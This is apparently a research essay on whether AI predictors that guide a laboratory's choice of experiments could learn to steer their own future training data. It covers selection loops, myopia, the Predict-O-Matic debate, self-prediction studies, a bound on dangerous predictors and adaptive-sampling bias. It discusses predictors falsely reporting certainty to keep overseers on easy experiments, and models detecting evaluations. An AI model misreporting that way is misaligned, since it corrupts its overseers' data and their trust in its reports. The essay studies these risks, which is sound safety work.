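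The 5-point spread is probably too large for well-studied assays, because models trained on the same ample data will make nearly the same forecasts. Their forecasts will differ more on assays with few results. Differences in accuracy between candidates would also weaken the effect, because the score would depend less on A's share.

This calculation assumes gradual differences, but an abrupt selector can reward a rare, large error. If one candidate in 1,000 reports 0.96 for B, a group of four has a 0.4% chance of including such a candidate, and the chance that at least one of twelve independent groups does is 4.7%. For a single group of 1,000, the chance is 63%. Such a candidate will almost certainly win its group, because the laboratory scores it only on A. The laboratory then stops running B, so ordinary training won't correct the winner as it would in the supervised unit test.

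### An experiment on current models

No one appears to have published a replication of the unit tests with language models. The closest recent work studies inherited traits, population-based training on fixed data, or rewards from users, and none of it combines an outer loop with data that the competing models helped select.

Researchers could combine them in a simulated laboratory where they know every experiment's true success rate. They would train small language models as forecasters, with ordinary per-example updates only, and let a selector favour experiments with uncertain forecasts. Populations like those of Xu and colleagues would then differ only in how the outer loop decides which models to copy:

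- by loss on a fixed test set
- by loss on the experiments that each model's own reports selected
- by loss on experiments that another model's reports selected
- at random

After training, the researchers would test every model on all the experiments, including those the selector had skipped. If outer loops pass the incentive on, models that compete on their own selected data should show false certainty about hard experiments more often than models in the other three groups. Reversing the selector's rule in some populations before training would help rule out general overconfidence as the explanation, because a selector that favours likely successes should reward false reports of likely failure instead.

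A negative result could mean that no false reporter arose. To check, the researchers could plant one in some populations and see whether selection spreads it. To test the estimates in the table, they could also vary the number of models and compare fresh starts with inherited weights. The compute required seems manageable. In most of their experiments, Xu and colleagues trained eight models on four GPUs each for 66 hours, or about 2,100 GPU-hours per population. Ten populations for each of the four rules would take about 84,000 GPU-hours at that scale, and much less with smaller forecasters.

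## Whether a predictor could learn to aim at its future data anyway

A predictor could develop a habit of steering toward easy experiments even if no update or outer loop rewarded it. This is possible because two networks that agree on every stored example can still behave differently once a laboratory acts on their answers.

Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without a gradient that runs through the outcomes. Two of them, selection among whole models and training without gradients, change what training rewards. The other two are that a network might learn to search over possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score, and that a habit that was harmless on historical data might carry over to a setting where predictions have effects.

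### An aim of being accurate in general

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, starts by noting that nobody knows what a large language model does internally when it predicts text. It might follow a loose collection of rules of thumb, or use a model of the world to work out the most likely observation. It might also be an agent that minimises its error on each word, or one that maximises its accuracy over the long run.

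The paper calls a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction it can, instead of choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. The researcher Abram Demski notes in *Partial Agency* that a colleague calls much the same thing "stop-gradients". But a stop-gradient is a feature of training, so using one doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be myopic.

If a myopic predictor and one that aims for low long-run error are both trained on stored results for assay B, which succeeds 60% of the time, both will report 0.6 and their training losses will be identical. In live use, a selector runs whichever assay looks less certain. The myopic predictor still reports 0.6 for B, but the other reports 0.96, so the laboratory runs the easier assay A instead.

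*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that training is more likely to produce a model that really pursues the intended objective when that objective is prediction, because prediction is simple. Hubinger and colleagues think that pre-training is relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, and that tools for inspecting networks may deal with the remaining risk. But we can't infer from simplicity whether the model will be myopic, because "minimise the error on this question" and "minimise error" are about equally simple.

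Another argument for expecting a long-run aim is that goal-directed reasoning handles hard problems better than a collection of fixed rules, so training on hard enough problems will favour it. This seems right, but it is only a reason to expect a predictor that reasons about how to answer well, and a myopic predictor can do that too.

A partly learned long-run aim would also make the predictor less accurate during training. Each time it mistook a stored question about B for a live one and reported 0.96, its expected loss would rise by 0.639 nats. If it did this on one stored question in a hundred, its average loss on B would rise by 0.006 nats, and gradient descent would weaken whatever produced the false reports. The aim could persist only if the predictor almost never made this mistake, or if the aim developed after the predictor could already tell stored questions from live ones.

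In a laboratory, a stored question and a live one may differ only in their date. The date may be enough for a predictor to tell them apart, since the live questions are always the most recent. Bengio and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 which found that language models can sometimes detect an evaluation, and possibly a training run, and change their behaviour accordingly. So the ability to tell the cases apart is no longer hypothetical, but these findings don't show that any model uses it to make its future data easier to predict. A model could behave differently in live use in many other ways, and nobody has explained why training would favour this one.

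### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Demski explored these questions in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which characters argue about what a powerful prediction machine will do. An intern worries that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine must somehow choose among them. A mathematician answers that the machine only adjusts its outputs toward past observations, and might cycle between predictions instead of settling on a self-fulfilling prophecy. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit from knowing what others don't and could therefore gain by causing surprises. Surprises would make the data harder to predict, so it is uncertain whether a predictor that learned to aim at its future data would make that data more predictable or less.

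John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replies that machine-learning systems are "dualists" about themselves. If the training data describe the predictor, it looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data, without treating the thing described as itself. It also can't use its answer as an input while still computing it. A stock analyst might notice that publishing a forecast would make it false, and look for one that would remain true once published. John_Maxwell argues that a predictor would need extra machinery to check how its forecasts affect their own accuracy, and that ordinary training doesn't supply it.

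Hubinger objected in the comments that a predictor with enough data about itself has to form some model of itself. The network would then contain the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its description of that machinery. Training favours simple networks, so he expects the two to merge, and the predictor would then represent the thing it describes as itself. John_Maxwell answered that a compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code. The comparison isn't close, because a compression program's method is written in advance, whereas a neural network learns nearly everything about how it predicts.

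Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that if developers score each forecast by what happens afterwards, training will favour predictors that take their own influence into account. He and John_Maxwell traced their disagreement to the training method. Finnveden was thinking of something closer to reinforcement learning, or an algorithm that tries changes until something works. He accepted that a predictor trained on a predefined set of outcomes would end up "pretty dualistic".

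A predictor may not need to simulate itself in detail to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a manager asks which assay the laboratory will run most next month, and the staff order supplies to match the answer, so that either of two answers would come true. A predictor with the rough belief that "the system on the manager's computer usually names the more predictable assay" would name that assay, and the laboratory would then run it. The result would confirm the belief, and retraining on that result would strengthen it. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell himself suggests that a belief in very good predictors could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies.

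A predictor's answer can't make itself true when the question is how likely B is to succeed if run, as in most retraining loops. Even if the predictor identified with a description of itself and foresaw exactly how the selector would respond, aiming to answer correctly would still lead it to report 0.6. Self-knowledge could let it steer its future data, but it would also need a reason to give a false answer.

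When a forecast does affect the result, data can drift toward the more predictable outcome with no aim at all. In a model by Vanessa Kosoy, from the same discussion, a system draws its prediction at random from its current beliefs. If it predicts X, then X happens 99% of the time and Y happens otherwise. If it predicts Y, then Y always happens. Let $f$ be the share of predictions that are Y. The share of outcomes that are Y is then

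$$f' = f+0.01\,(1-f),$$

which is larger than $f$ unless $f$ is already 1. The system believes that its predictions have no effect and simply learns the frequencies it sees, so in the end it predicts only Y. In the 70/30 example from *Predictors as Agents*, there is no such drift because both outcomes are certain once predicted.

How fast the share of X falls depends on which data the developers use for retraining. If they use plenty of data from the latest round only, the share falls from 50% to 5% in about 230 rounds. If the system learns from all past outcomes equally, the share falls in proportion to $n^{-0.01}$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes so far. The same drop would take $10^{100}$ times as much data as the system started with, so this effect hardly matters for a laboratory that keeps its old results in the training data.

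### Whether models can predict themselves

Hubinger's objection depends on a network being able to use its own machinery to predict itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have this kind of advantage in predicting themselves. They asked a model to predict something about its response to a prompt, such as the second character or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate session and compared its response with the prediction.

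They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If self-prediction relied only on these examples, the two models should do about equally well on new kinds of task. They did not:

| Model whose behaviour is in question | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
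| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama's 17-point advantage in predicting itself is more striking because GPT-4o is the more capable model. Extra training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 had only a 0.8-point advantage in predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without giving it information about how its answers to other prompts would change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. So the model wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

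These results give some support to both sides of the Predict-O-Matic debate. Before the special training, the models did little or no better than always guessing the most common response, which fits John_Maxwell's view that self-knowledge doesn't come automatically. Binder and colleagues suspect that a trained model runs its usual computation internally and then reads off a property of the result, though they didn't test this directly. That would be the kind of sharing Hubinger expected.

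The models failed on harder versions of the task, such as predicting the main character of a story they would write, and their training didn't consistently help them coordinate with copies of themselves. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so these failures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even a predictor that could foresee its own output would also need to foresee the selector's reaction before it could steer its future data.

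### Imitation and retraining on a model's own outputs

A language model used as a predictor has usually learned from text written by people with their own aims. Bengio and colleagues think that learning to imitate such text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the related point that a purely predictive model would act to make the world easier to predict only if it was predicting an agent that would do so.

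For example, the training text may include reports by scientists who were tired of an assay and declared the question settled. A model that continues a report in the same style might then give B a 96% chance of success. But imitation is only a weak reason to expect a drive toward easy data, because scientists have different aims, and some exaggerate an experiment's uncertainty to win funding for it. If developers also train the model on measured results for B, its reported probability will move back toward 60%.

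Imitated agents also tend to plan badly. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) identifies two reasons. One is that a model treats its own actions as evidence of things it never observed. Suppose it learned from an expert who bought a stock only when she knew the price would rise. When the model imitates her, it buys at random and then predicts a profit, because every purchase in its data led to one.

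The other reason is that a model chooses its first move as if a less competent agent will make the later ones. In the paper's example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first move wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its users then ask for the moves of a player who won. Only one in four random players who open with a diamond wins, so two-thirds of the winners opened with a heart. The model therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, although it would win every game it opened with a diamond.

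Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such a model on its own actions and their results removes both problems in the limit, and they confirm the improvement with small models on simple games. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. The model becomes a more coherent agent even though every update just trains it to predict stored data.

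The same thing could happen in a laboratory that asks a model to propose experiments. Suppose the model's records begin with equal numbers of runs of A and B, and each record notes whether the predictor's top prediction came true, which happens in 95% of runs of A and 60% of runs of B. The laboratory asks for the kind of experiment found in records where the prediction came true, runs what the model proposes, and retrains it on the latest results. Each round then multiplies the odds of proposing A by $0.95/0.6\approx1.58$.

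| Times retrained | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of proposing assay A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 89% | 91% |

Here the selection comes from asking the model for successful predictions, and retraining compounds it. A predictor that only reports how likely each assay is to succeed isn't asked for successful predictions, so retraining doesn't turn it into an agent in this way. The danger is greatest when one model both proposes experiments and learns from records that label accurate predictions as successes.

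### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues respond in general terms to the worry that a predictor might acquire a hidden aim by accident. They argue that dangerous predictors are extremely rare among predictors with a similar loss, and that nothing in training favors them.

Developers first specify a harmful event. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the design's guardrail in place, would raise the log odds of that event by more than a set threshold, compared with a system that never answers. The argument then sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. At any step of training,

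$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution that training starts from. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies the share by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

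Bengio and colleagues give a short proof of the inequality, which follows almost directly from the premises. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all bands can't be larger. They assume that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, and they argue but don't prove that both factors are small. A finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ isn't enough by itself, because a value of a billion in the example would make the bound 1, which rules nothing out.

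The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction to let the chatbot gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent of one another, the share of predictors that made all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, since real errors aren't independent.

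The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ relies on consequence-invariant training, which gives no signal about what a predictor's deployed answers cause. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if something it responds to, such as the size of the gradients, happened to be correlated with danger. An appendix combines these considerations into a bound on the share of dangerous predictors within one band:

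$$\exp\big(K+K^{\mu}+\ln N-d\,\Psi\big).$$

$K$ measures the accidental correlation, $K^{\mu}$ measures how far the starting distribution favours dangerous predictors, and $N$ is the number of error patterns that would produce the harm. The last term makes the bound small. It multiplies $d$, roughly the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, by a rarity factor $\Psi$. This result depends on further assumptions about the geometry of the band. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that $\Psi$ can collapse if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the predictor that barely affect its loss.

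Nobody can calculate either factor in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. Sampling random networks wouldn't help much either, because hardly any untrained network has a loss as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who doubt the premise about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal Bayesian answer, and it is then safe if a guardrail based on that answer would be safe. This result doesn't cover predictors partway through training.

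### How many errors steering would take

A single error is enough to steer a laboratory away from assay B. Suppose developers define the harmful event as the laboratory giving up B, and one in 100 predictors at some level of loss is falsely certain about B. Then $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least 0.01. If training could increase the share of such predictors tenfold, the bound would allow a 10% chance of a predictor that stops the laboratory from running B, so the theorem would still hold but offer little reassurance.

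In a larger laboratory, the answer depends on how much steering counts as harmful. Suppose there are 200 hard assays, and a predictor has an independent 1% chance of false certainty about each. On average it will wrongly rule out two of them, and 87% of such predictors will rule out at least one. The chance of ruling out half is less than one in $10^{140}$. So if errors are independent, a few gaps in the data are nearly inevitable, but a large-scale shift to easy experiments is practically impossible.

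But the errors may share a cause. If all 200 assays use living cells, one wrong weight on that feature could produce all 200 false reports by adding 2.8 to each assay's log odds of success, enough to turn a report of 0.6 into 0.96. General overconfidence wouldn't have the same effect on a selector that ranks assays by uncertainty. Doubling every assay's log odds, for example, makes all the reports more extreme but leaves the ranking unchanged.

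Whether training corrects the wrong weight depends on the data and the objective. If the laboratory has stored results for many of the cell-based assays, gradient descent will reduce the mistake. If it has stored none, the mistake doesn't raise an ordinary predictor's training loss, so it lies along the kind of flat direction that weakens the bound. Bengio and colleagues' proposed objective would still penalise false certainty about an assay with no results, if training covers such questions.

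The argument from coordination is more convincing against a predictor with a lasting aim of getting easy data. Such a predictor would have to change its errors to suit the selector's rule while still predicting stored results for the same assays correctly. One wrong weight can't do both, so predictors with such an aim should be much rarer than predictors that cause a gap by mistake. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude such honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their theorem.

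## Estimation bias in adaptively collected data

Selective sampling can mislead an honest predictor even about the experiments the laboratory ran. In adaptively collected data, earlier results influence what the laboratory samples next, so the plain average is often wrong in a predictable direction, even if the laboratory records every result correctly. A predictor that does Bayesian updating correctly can ignore how the laboratory chose its experiments, but only under conditions that a retraining loop can easily break.

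### Why unlucky starts persist

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, study procedures that sample one of several options in each round, for a fixed number of rounds. They prove that every option's sample mean is, on average, no higher than its true mean if the selection rule meets two conditions:

- *Exploit*: if the rule picks an option when its average so far is low, it would also pick it if that average were higher and everything else were the same.
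- *Independence of irrelevant options*: when the rule passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks.

With only two options, the first condition is enough. The bias disappears only if an option's results don't affect how often the rule samples it.

The bias arises because an option that starts with lucky results gets more samples, which pull its average back down toward its true value, while an option that starts with unlucky results gets fewer, so its average tends to stay too low. Many common rules sample this way, including the greedy rule and upper-confidence-bound methods, which give a bonus to options with few samples.

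### Three rounds with two assays

In the paper's smallest example, which has three rounds, a laboratory has two new assays, D and E, that each succeed half the time. It runs each once and then repeats whichever did better, choosing D if they tie. The four possible pairs of first results are equally likely.

| First result of D | First result of E | Third run | Expected sample mean of D | Expected sample mean of E |
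|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | D | 0.75 | 1 |
| Success | Failure | D | 0.75 | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | D | 0.25 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | E | 0 | 0.75 |

Each of the last two columns averages 0.4375, so both assays look worse than they are by 0.0625. In general, if the success rates are $\mu_D$ and $\mu_E$, the biases are

$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_D(1-\mu_D)\,\mu_E\quad\text{for D},\qquad -\tfrac12\,\mu_E(1-\mu_E)(1-\mu_D)\quad\text{for E}.$$

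The bias is largest when a single result can determine whether an assay runs again. Suppose assays A and B succeed 95% and 60% of the time. If the laboratory breaks ties in favor of A, it will nearly always repeat A regardless of B's result, and B's bias is only −0.006. If it breaks ties in favor of B, B's first result usually determines whether it repeats B, and B's bias is −0.114.

The individual results are not skewed at all. On average, the laboratory runs D 1.75 times and gets 0.875 successes, which is exactly half. The bias appears because a laboratory's estimate rests on fewer runs when the first one went badly. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that covers any sampling rule. If $\hat\mu$ is an option's sample mean and $N$ is the number of times the laboratory sampled it, then

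$$\text{bias}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]} .$$

For D, the covariance is 0.109 and the expected number of runs is 1.75, which again gives −0.0625.

How much of this bias a predictor picks up depends on whether it estimates the assays' success rates separately or together. A network that fits each assay separately will predict roughly that assay's sample mean. A network that uses one estimate for many assays with the same success rate will do better, because per-example training weights every run equally and so recovers the pooled rate of one half. But if the assays' true rates differ, the pooled estimate is weighted toward the rates of the assays the selector ran most.

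### How large the bias gets

In simulations by Nie and colleagues, two options had true means of 1 and 0.75, and individual results varied around them with a standard deviation of 1. After eight rounds, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.29, depending on the selection method, which is at least as large as the difference between the two true means. They also ran 10,000 trials with five options, and at least three of the five averages were too low in 59% to 74% of them. If each average were independently as likely to be too high as too low, this would be expected in 50% of trials.

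The bias fades only if the selector keeps sampling every option. With a rule that chose at random one time in ten, the bias was close to zero in long runs. With the greedy rule, the bias was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds because the rule had stopped sampling some options after a few bad results.

*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) proves that an option's sample mean converges to the option's true mean if the number of samples from it grows without limit. If only the *expected* number grows without limit, the sample mean may not converge. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst abandons an option forever if its first result is extreme enough. If the cutoff is set so that this happens 5% of the time, the expected number of samples still grows without limit, but 5% of analysts are left with a single misleading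 result.

Researchers who design adaptive trials often do not measure this bias. In *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, Song, Williams and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research and biostatistics. Bias in the estimates was relevant to 35 of them, but only eight measured it. Statistical power was relevant to 32, and 26 of those measured it. So there is less evidence on the size of the bias in realistic designs than one might expect for such an old problem.

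### When the bias changes sign

The theorem of Nie and colleagues applies when the option and the number of rounds are both fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues show that relaxing either condition can reverse the bias. If good results make the laboratory stop sooner, the averages tend to be too high. For example, a laboratory that runs assay B until its first success will record a success rate of 0.766 on average, although the true rate is 0.6.

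Choosing which result to report also biases the estimate. In the three-round example, suppose the laboratory reports only the assay with the higher sample mean. That assay is often just the one with luckier results, so the reported mean averages 0.6875, which is too high by 0.1875, even though each assay's sample mean, taken separately, is too low on average.

When a procedure combines all of these, the direction of the overall bias can be hard to predict. Shin and colleagues determine it for lil'UCB, an algorithm that samples adaptively, stops once one option has received far more samples than the rest, and chooses that option. They prove that the chosen option's sample mean is biased upward, whatever the true means. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) also distinguishes bias due to early stopping from bias due to adaptive allocation, and notes that the estimated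 difference between two treatments can be biased in either direction. With A and B, for instance, the three-round procedure exaggerates A's lead by about 0.10 if ties go to B and understates it by about 0.01 if ties go to A.

A selector that favors uncertain experiments does not meet the Exploit condition, since a higher average can make it less likely to choose an experiment again. The covariance formula still applies. Suppose a laboratory runs an assay twice and adds a third run only if the first two results differ. B's sample mean then averages 0.616 instead of 0.6, and A's averages 0.964 instead of 0.95. For an assay that succeeds 40% of the time, the sample mean averages 0.384. All three estimates move away from one half, so the assays look more predictable than they are. As before, the bias arises because only some errors get corrected. The laboratory runs an assay again if it looks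 uncertain by chance, but not if it looks certain by chance.

### Why a Bayesian can ignore the selection

A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior distribution over the unknown success rates, $\theta$, and updates it on the results. Let $a_t$ be the experiment in round $t$, $y_t$ its result and $\mathcal D_{t-1}$ the data recorded before that round. If the selector chooses $a_t$ with probability $d_t(a_t\mid\mathcal D_{t-1})$, the posterior is

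$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_t d_t(a_t\mid\mathcal D_{t-1})\;p(y_t\mid a_t,\theta).$$

The selection probabilities may depend on past results in any way, but they don't contain $\theta$. They multiply the expression by the same number for every value of $\theta$, so they cancel when the posterior is scaled to sum to one. The posterior is therefore the same as for a laboratory that planned the same experiments in advance and got the same results.

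This is a case of ignorability. *Inference and missing data* (Rubin, 1976) showed that Bayesian inference can ignore the process that causes missing data under two conditions. Given the observed values, the chance that a value is missing must not depend on the missing values, and the parameters of that process must be distinct from $\theta$. Here the missing data are the results of experiments the laboratory didn't run. Inference about how an estimate would vary over repeated samples also requires that the pattern of missing data not depend on the observed values. Adaptive selection breaks that condition by design, which is why the sample mean has a bias that the posterior doesn't need to correct.

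The three-round example shows how both can be true. Suppose the true rates of D and E vary between laboratories, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is a Beta(1, 1) prior. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the posterior is Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$, with mean $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. The table groups many such laboratories by their results on D.

| Results on D | Share of laboratories | Sample mean | Posterior mean | Average true rate |
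|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two failures | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One success, one failure | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two successes | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| All laboratories | 1 | 0.458 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The posterior mean is exactly right in every row, including the first, where the laboratory stopped running D because of a bad result. The sample mean is too low overall.

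The bias of the sample mean is an average over possible results for one fixed success rate, while the posterior describes which success rates are plausible given the results observed. If we fix both rates at 0.5, as in the first version of the example, the posterior mean for D averages 0.490, so it too has a small bias for those fixed rates. But nobody in the laboratory knows that the rates are 0.5, and these errors cancel when averaged over all the rates the prior allows.

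The same argument applies to an analyst who decides which assay to report after seeing the data. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, quotes Philip Dawid's observation that classical statistics requires an adjustment for this choice and Bayesian statistics does not. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, note that earlier analyses attributed the absence of a Bayesian adjustment to priors that treat the parameters as independent.

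The Bayesian reply is strong, and it applies even to a predictor that steers on purpose. Suppose a predictor whose reports depend only on the recorded data falsely reports 0.96 for B to keep the laboratory on A. A successor that computes the exact posterior will remain uncertain about B rather than inherit a false belief.

Estimates that are correct on average are still little help to an unlucky laboratory. When the greedy selector drops assay C after one failure, the predictor's estimate of 0.3 is a correct posterior, but in a quarter of such cases C's true rate is 0.9 and the laboratory never finds out. The influence of a prior normally fades as data accumulate, but an abandoned assay produces no more data, so the error from a bad prior persists.

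### When the reply fails

The selection probabilities cancel only if everything that influenced the selector, apart from pure chance, is in the recorded data. *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019) states the requirement from the other direction: selection must not depend on unobserved data. Suppose a technician can tell B's good reagent batches, with their 95% success rate, from the equally common poor ones, with 25%. She runs B on 90% of the good batches and 10% of the poor ones, and records only the results. The success rate in the data is then

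$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.25=0.88,$$

although B succeeds on only 60% of all batches. This error is far larger than the 0.0625 in the three-round example, and more data of the same kind will only make the predictor more confident in it.

A selection rule can also carry information about $\theta$ without anyone looking at a particular sample. Kristensen and Parner simulate a small trial with a true effect of 2, in which the investigator may stop halfway if the average so far exceeds a threshold. The halfway average was 0.77, the trial continued, and the final average was 0.88. An analyst who treats the stopping rule as uninformative gets a posterior mean of 0.89. A second analyst believes that investigators usually set the threshold about 0.5 below the true effect. Since the trial continued, the threshold must have been at least 0.77, so this analyst infers that the effect is probably above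 1.27 and gets a posterior mean of 1.62. The example shows how much the assumption can change the estimate, though one simulated trial can't show that the second analysis is generally more accurate.

The assumption is even stronger in models with many parameters. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) argues that ignoring the selection process in such models often amounts to a firm prior belief that there is almost no selection bias. For example, suppose 10,000 features of an experiment each have a small random effect on whether a scientist picks it, and a separate random effect on whether it succeeds. The effects mostly cancel, so the correlation between the two totals is typically only about 0.01. But scientists pick experiments partly because they know something about which ones succeed, so the real correlation may be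 much larger. Linero's analysis covers regression models, so it is a reason for caution about neural networks but doesn't directly apply to them.

A misspecified model causes problems even when the records are complete. Suppose the predictor can't distinguish A from B and fits a single success rate to both. If the laboratory runs them equally often, the estimate converges to 0.775. If it runs A nine times in ten, the estimate converges to 0.915. The selection probabilities still cancel from the formula, but the selector now determines which wrong estimate the predictor converges to. The active learner that never queried a mislabelled pocket of data was an extreme case of this. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* proposes rules for choosing informative experiments and concedes that they all assume a correct set of hypotheses, which may be their main weakness.

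A trained network usually only approximates the posterior. If it minimises log loss on the stored results and can fit each assay separately, it reproduces the sample mean, along with its bias. For an assay with one failure and no successes, it would forecast 0, whereas the posterior mean under the uniform prior is 1/3. Developers often penalise large weights or stop training early, which pulls extreme forecasts toward some default. This helps, but the default may not match how often untested assays succeed.

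A selector that runs the most promising assay also tends to pick one whose chance of success the network has overestimated through approximation error. Suppose 20 assays all succeed 60% of the time, and the network's forecasts for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest forecast will be about 0.79 on average, but the assay selected will still succeed only 60% of the time.

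### A selector that reads the predictor's internal outputs

Selectors often use more than a predictor's published probability. They may also use the disagreement between several copies of the network, the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, or the activations of a hidden layer. Laboratories rarely store these numbers with the results, so they seem to be the kind of unrecorded input that makes the Bayesian reply fail.

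If the predictor learned only from the recorded data, the selection probabilities still cancel, even if nobody saved its internal outputs or could interpret them. Those outputs depend only on the recorded data and on random choices made in training, such as the starting weights, and the random choices carry no information about the assays.

Bias arises when the predictor has information that its successor won't get. Suppose the predictor receives a photograph of each reagent batch and correctly forecasts 0.95 for good batches and 0.25 for poor ones. The selector uses these forecasts to make the same choices as the technician, and the laboratory stores the results without the photographs. A successor trained on those records will forecast 0.88 for B. A predictor pretrained on scientific papers can cause a similar error if its successor is trained only on the laboratory's results. Suppose half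 of all new assays succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, and the predictor can use the papers to tell which kind an assay is in 80% of cases. If the laboratory runs only the assays that look good, 74% of its runs succeed. A successor that treats those assays as typical will predict a 74% success rate for the rest, but their true rate is 26%.

Storing the photographs would solve the first problem if the successor used them. Storing the earlier predictor's forecast for every batch, including those the selector rejected, would also solve it. The selector's choice depended on the photograph only through that forecast, so a successor that accounts for the forecast can ignore the selection. It would estimate B's success rate as 95% after a high forecast and 25% after a low one. Since half of all batches got each forecast, it could also recover the overall rate of 60%. When a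 person makes the final choice, the record would also have to include whatever else that person noticed, which is much harder to store.

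## Correcting the bias with selection probabilities

Assay B has a true success rate of 60%, but it looks 88% successful because the technician runs it mostly on good reagent batches. Suppose she had instead decided at random whether to run the assay on each batch, with a 90% chance for good batches and a 10% chance for poor ones, and had recorded the chance each time. The laboratory could then recover the true rate by inverse-probability weighting, which divides each observation's contribution by its selection probability. It would not need to store anything else she noticed.

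### The correction in two lines

Let $d_t$ be the chance that the selector runs the assay on batch $t$, and let $Q_t$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Let $y_t$ be the result that the batch would give. A random draw decides $Q_t$, so given everything known before the draw,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Q_t}{d_t}\,y_t\right] &= d_t\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[y_t]}{d_t}+(1-d_t)\cdot 0\\
&=\mathbb{E}[y_t].
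\end{aligned}$$

The laboratory takes the mean of $Q_t y_t/d_t$ over all batches, counting skipped batches as zero. A run on a good batch counts as 1.11 runs and a run on a poor batch as ten, so the estimate averages $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.25=0.6$.

The same weights correct a predictor's measured error. A laboratory that runs assay A nine times in ten sees an average log loss of 0.246 nats, compared with 0.436 for an even split. To estimate the loss for an even split, it multiplies each loss on A by $0.5/0.9=0.56$ and each loss on B by $0.5/0.1=5$. The expected average is then 0.436 again, and the apparent improvement disappears. (The same cancellation makes honest reports optimal in the scoring scheme of Chen and colleagues.)

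If the selector never runs B, there are no B results to reweight. The weighted average comes to $0.5\times0.199=0.099$ and lacks the 0.336 that B should contribute. No formula can recover the missing part from the records alone, because they would be the same whether B always succeeded or always failed. Estimating it would require an assumption about how B resembles other assays. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, prove that the weighted estimate falls short by exactly the share of the total loss that comes from the ignored experiments.

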